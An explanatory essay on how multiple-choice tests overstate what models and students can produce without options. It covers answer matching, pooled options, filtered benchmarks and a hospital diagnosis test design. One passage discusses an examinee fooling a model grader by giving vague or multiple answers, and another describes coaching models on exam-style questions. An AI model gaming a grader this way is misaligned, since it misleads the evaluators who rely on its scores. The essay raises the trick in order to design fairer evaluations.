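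Researchers also need a realistic idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine AI systems' performance closely but apply little of the same scepticism to the human standard. It uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's mistakes as slips while counting a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks an ability.

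Ovcharov's law exam, for example, still has no human baseline for answering from the options alone. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that comparing machines with people requires rigorously testing both on the same task. Testing two physicians or twelve volunteers is a start, but those samples are too small to give a reliable baseline.

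### Coaching

People differed in their skill at using answer options long before AI models took exams. WGU Labs says that students from wealthier American school districts often get more practice with important tests and more teaching about how to take them. A carelessly written question then favours these students over others who know the subject equally well. In one WGU Labs example, the question stem ends in "an", so only the option that begins with a vowel fits. WGU Labs mentions this inequality among students as a motive for its study, but didn't measure it or estimate how many points coaching adds.

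Coaching weakens the argument that human scores can be trusted because everyone faces the same format. If only coached students notice a clue in the answer options, a university place may go to the student with the better tutor. People who don't question students' use of elimination are overlooking a problem they would probably notice in a model.

Developers can coach models too. Griot and colleagues describe two small models adapted for medicine. Meerkat-7B, trained on exam-style questions, did 18.6% better on medical benchmarks than the model it was built on. Meditron-7B improved by only 4%, despite being trained on a much larger collection of clinical texts.

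Meerkat must have learned some medicine from the exam questions, so this doesn't prove that it learned test technique. But it also did better than its starting model on the English questions about the Glianorex, where there were no real facts to know. It didn't do better on the French versions of the same questions, as one might expect if it had learned patterns in how English exam questions are written.

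If the aim is to find out whether a person or a model can answer without options, both should meet the same standard, but the evidence needed may differ. Among ordinary students, scores for choosing answers and for producing them are highly correlated, so a good score with options is reasonable evidence that a student can answer without them. The same score is weaker evidence for a model, or for a student who has spent a year drilling past questions, because the correlation depends on how ordinary students learn the subject, and neither learned it that way.

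## How can a test separate checking from producing?

A test maker can change a test to measure directly whether a model, or a heavily drilled student, can answer without options. The main things to vary are when the options appear, how many appear together, and whether they appear at all.

### Showing the options late

The smallest change is to show the options later. The examinee produces and writes down an answer from the stem alone, then sees the options and picks one. Marking stays as easy as in any multiple-choice test. This suits a test maker who wants to claim that examinees can reason their way to an answer and needs options only for convenience.

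The design works only if the examinee does little reasoning at the second stage, when the options appear. Most reasoning models reason again at that stage, and Raman and colleagues warn that they can still eliminate options or use clues in them. Qwen3 models are an exception, because a tester can switch off their reasoning for the second stage. For the other models, the final choice is weak evidence of whether they can produce the answer themselves.

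Raman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately. To do this, the test maker has to grade the answer from the first stage as well as the letter from the second, and so still needs a way to grade free answers.

Another solution is to have a different model do the second stage. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had small models answer 1,140 MMLU questions without seeing the options, and a language model then matched each answer to an option. GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same as in the ordinary format (81.6% against 81.8%), while Qwen2.5 7B lost almost six points. With the same matching step, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 2.6 and 4.7 points higher when they could see the options while writing their answers.

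That looks like a small benefit from options, but the second stage still supplies some of that benefit. The matching model had to choose one of the options, so a wrong answer could earn the mark if it was closer to the key than to any distractor. To prevent this, the matching model must be allowed to return "none of these".

### One candidate at a time

A test can also show the question with one proposed answer and ask whether that answer is right. This format isolates checking, so it suits claims about that skill, such as the claim that a high scorer can review other people's calculations.

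This method requires more judgments, up to one for every option. Someone who remembers accepting 23 in the remainder item can reject 128 without dividing, so different examinees should judge different candidates. A model can judge each candidate in a separate conversation.

Scoring matters as much as presentation. If examinees get credit only when they judge every answer in a set correctly, the score doesn't show how well they check single answers. A more useful report would give the number of correct answers they accepted and the number of wrong answers they rejected. An employer may care much more about one of these than the other.

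Hanna and Feng tried a version that restores the guarantee that one option is correct. A model rated each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the highest-rated option counted as its choice. Three of the four models gave mostly multiples of five, so ties were common. On MMLU, the tie-breaking rule determined whether the model was right on 4.9% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also failed on options such as "all of the above", which nobody can judge without seeing the other options. On the 78 questions with such an option, models scored 12 to 23 points lower than in the ordinary format.

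### Mixing the options of several questions

Some test makers want to keep exact marking but make elimination harder. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combine the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list. The model must answer every question and may use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five answers correctly falls from about one in a thousand to one in 1.9 million.

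They call the accuracy a model loses in this format its elimination credit. On the reading benchmark QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The term is a little misleading, because a model that picks the option it finds most likely will also do worse when more of the options are plausible. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, which may have increased the loss. Since the correct answers are still in the list, a high score shows only that a model is good at selecting.

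The pooled format is more informative when some correct answers are missing and the model may answer "none". With two of every five correct answers removed, seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for at least 87% of the questions that had no answer, compared with 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In an ordinary format with "none of these" printed among the options, every model made this mistake less often, but ten of the eleven also wrongly answered "none" more often when a correct option was present. Printing the option apparently makes models more likely to choose it, so this format isn't a neutral test of whether they notice that nothing fits.

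### Removing the options and matching the answers

Removing the options leaves only production, but then someone has to grade answers worded in many different ways. In answer matching, the examinee answers without seeing the options, and a second model compares that answer with a reference answer, usually the key from the multiple-choice version. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem because it only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

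Chandak and colleagues gave their matchers fairly strict instructions. An answer had to include everything in the reference but could be more specific, such as "Labrador" for "dog". Numbers had to be within 1% of the reference.

To validate the method, they graded Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems in several ways, and compared each set of grades with those of a program that checks free mathematical answers by fixed rules. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

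> π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the two sets of grades agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and m is the average of the shares that the two graders mark correct. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and a careless grader marks them all correct. The grader agrees with the true grades 70% of the time, but m is 0.85, so Pₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

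| How the model was graded | Agreement with true grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Taking the option the model was most likely to write | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| True-or-false verdicts on one option at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging free answers without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching free answers to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching free answers to the reference | 0.98 |

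Since about half of the answers were right, 0.97 means the small matcher misgraded only about 1.5% of them. DeepSeek V3, which is hundreds of times larger, did much worse when it had to judge the answers without the reference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the program graded the same written answers, whereas the multiple-choice test made the model answer again, and models don't solve the same problems every time. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the problems, never solves 36%, and solves each of the rest half the time. The agreement between two sets of its free answers would be only 0.76. Even so, 0.26 is so low that this inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

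No program can grade most of the questions in MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers from each benchmark by hand. They based the comparison on the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and to have only one correct answer. Small Qwen3 matchers agreed with the human grades almost as closely as the two graders agreed with each other, and larger matchers agreed as closely. When leading models judged answers without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

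The two people also had to rely on the reference answers, because the questions covered so many specialist subjects. The result therefore shows that a model can replace a person in comparing an answer with the key, but both would misgrade answers if the key were wrong.

This validation treats the grade for the free answer as the truth, which is right if the test is meant to measure production. But for a firm that hires people to check calculations, low agreement between multiple choice and free answers doesn't count against multiple choice. Showing one candidate answer at a time would be closer to that job than answer matching.

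### Questions that don't survive

Removing the options also means losing some questions, as happened with the American medical exam. The table shows how many benchmark questions were left after different checks.

| Questions | Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues | A model rated whether each question was answerable without options | About 12,000 | 5,500 |
| A sample of those 5,500 | Two people checked that each was specific and had one answer | 800 | 493 |
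| GPQA-Diamond, Chandak and colleagues | The same two people, same check | 198 | 126 |
| MMLU-Pro, Raman and colleagues | A program removed stems with unsuitable wording | 12,032 | 7,130 |

Chandak and colleagues say that filtering cut the dataset by more than half. This is true of MMLU-Pro but not of GPQA-Diamond, which kept 64% of its questions. If the sample was typical, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro questions would pass both checks. The program kept more of MMLU-Pro, partly because a rule about wording can't detect that a question has two good answers.

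Conversion also changes the mix of questions. In MMLU-Pro, the share from law, psychology and history fell considerably, while questions with numerical answers were more likely to remain. The converted test therefore underrepresents part of what the original covered. Its scores are not comparable with published multiple-choice scores unless the researchers recalculate those using only the remaining questions.

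Wrong answers are hard to interpret unless the questions have been carefully filtered. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a pool of models the GPQA-Diamond questions without options, and for 12.7% of the questions, every model was wrong. Some of these may be extremely hard, and others may have a second good answer that the key doesn't include.

New tests can avoid much of this. Raman and colleagues advise writing stems that never refer to the options and deciding in advance what counts as the correct free answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several reference answers when more than one is right. Neither is enough for translations, summaries or proofs, which have too many acceptable versions to list.

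### Can an examinee fool the matcher?

Removing the options moves the problem to grading, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out, and model graders can be biased, inconsistent or open to manipulation. Inconsistency seems to be a minor problem when graders have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, models from three companies independently graded 850 free answers and agreed unanimously on 805 of them. Average accuracy ranged from 70.2% to 71.1%, depending on the grader. Chandak and colleagues also found no sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

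Manipulation is a more serious worry, because no examinee in these tests was trying to fool the grader. Chandak and colleagues mention that a model could give a vague answer or several answers at once, but they didn't test this. They instruct the matcher to allow additional correct answers in a response and not to assess correctness, so a model that listed five diagnoses might pass if one of them matched the reference. Requiring a single final answer would prevent this particular trick.

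They also suggest publishing a multiple-choice score next to the answer-matching score. If a model did well only under answer matching, people would have a reason to look at its answers more closely.

### Reporting both formats

Giving the same questions with and without answer options shows how much the options help. People should take only one version of each question, as the Leiden trial showed, but a model can take both in separate conversations.

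A test maker who already runs a multiple-choice test on models can expect to pay at most about twice as much to run it both with and without options. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher. The models wrote longer responses when they had options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or examined each option.

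Comparing only the average results for each format can miss most of what changes between them. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, tested seven models on six cases in both formats, producing 42 pairs of results.

| | Passed without options | Failed without options |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with options | 2 | 6 |
| Failed with options | 10 | 24 |

The models passed 8 times with options and 12 times without, a difference of only four, yet 16 of the 42 results changed between formats. *ClinEdge* takes this as evidence that the format matters. But a model might pass a case once and fail it the next time in the same format, so repeated runs are needed to tell how many of the 16 changes are due to the format. One case, about the neck, accounts for six of the ten passes that occurred only without options. The four-way table is still a better way to report results than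 two averages, because it separates questions where the options helped from questions where they misled.

Both scores are also needed to see whether the format changes the ranking of models. On GPQA-Diamond, Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20 points without options, and the best model they tested scored about 60%, though the models are now old. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped sharply in the ranking, as did Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on MMLU-Pro. Some small commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano, perhaps because their developers had optimised them for conversation. With only 126 GPQA-Diamond questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of over four points, so small changes in rank could easily be due to chance.

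The six news chatbots kept their order without options, partly because GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, lost 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 and Grok 4 lost 13. The options had narrowed the differences between strong and weak models. Rankings are more likely to change when two models have similar scores but gain different amounts from the options. In the pooling experiment on QuALITY, for instance, gpt-oss-120b was 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B with ordinary options and about two points behind with pooled ones.

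### What leading benchmarks do now

Multiple choice was still prominent in model announcements in 2024, when it made up 66% of the tasks Meta reported for Llama 3.1, according to Raman and colleagues. At least one widely used comparison has since moved towards having models produce answers. This is the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines the results of its tests on models from many developers. Raschka describes version 5.0 as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

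In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the general category now consists entirely of open questions, in two parts. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge. A language model checks whether each answer is equivalent to the reference, which is answer matching, though the methodology calls it something else. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and gives separate credit for accuracy and for a low rate of hallucination, or false answers, so guessing is rewarded less.

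Other additions go beyond questions and answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis added a test of automating workflows, with private test material. In GDPval-AA, an earlier addition, the examinee has to produce documents, slides and spreadsheets like those professionals make. VentureBeat reports that the scores come from blind comparisons between pairs of outputs, so the grader does the selecting.

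Eltahir and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that language model evaluation still relies heavily on multiple choice, mainly because grading it is exact and takes few resources.

### A specification for one test

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a written emergency case and suggests a diagnosis before any doctor has proposed one. The hospital could specify the test as follows.

1. The claim is that the model names the correct diagnosis from a written case without seeing possible answers. The hospital won't use the score as evidence that the model can examine patients or choose treatments.
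2. The doubtful step would be from success with options to success without them, so the main score comes from free answers.
3. Doctors write 400 cases in the proportions that the emergency department sees. Two other doctors answer each case without options. If they find more than one defensible diagnosis, the writers add detail or replace the case with another of the same type, so that the mix doesn't change. With 400 cases, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about five points.
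4. The model must give one final diagnosis, and a list earns nothing. A matcher compares the diagnosis with the reference. Doctors also grade the first model's 400 answers by hand, which would take about seven hours at a minute each. If 40% of the answers are wrong and the matcher passes 3% of those, it raises the score by 1.2 points, which the hospital could tolerate.
5. The model also answers 100 of the cases with five options, in separate conversations. The hospital reports these results in a four-way table but doesn't add them to the main score.

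If the hospital later wants the same software to review diagnoses doctors have already made, it needs a different test. Each case would come with one proposed diagnosis, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the report would give the share of correct diagnoses the software accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected.
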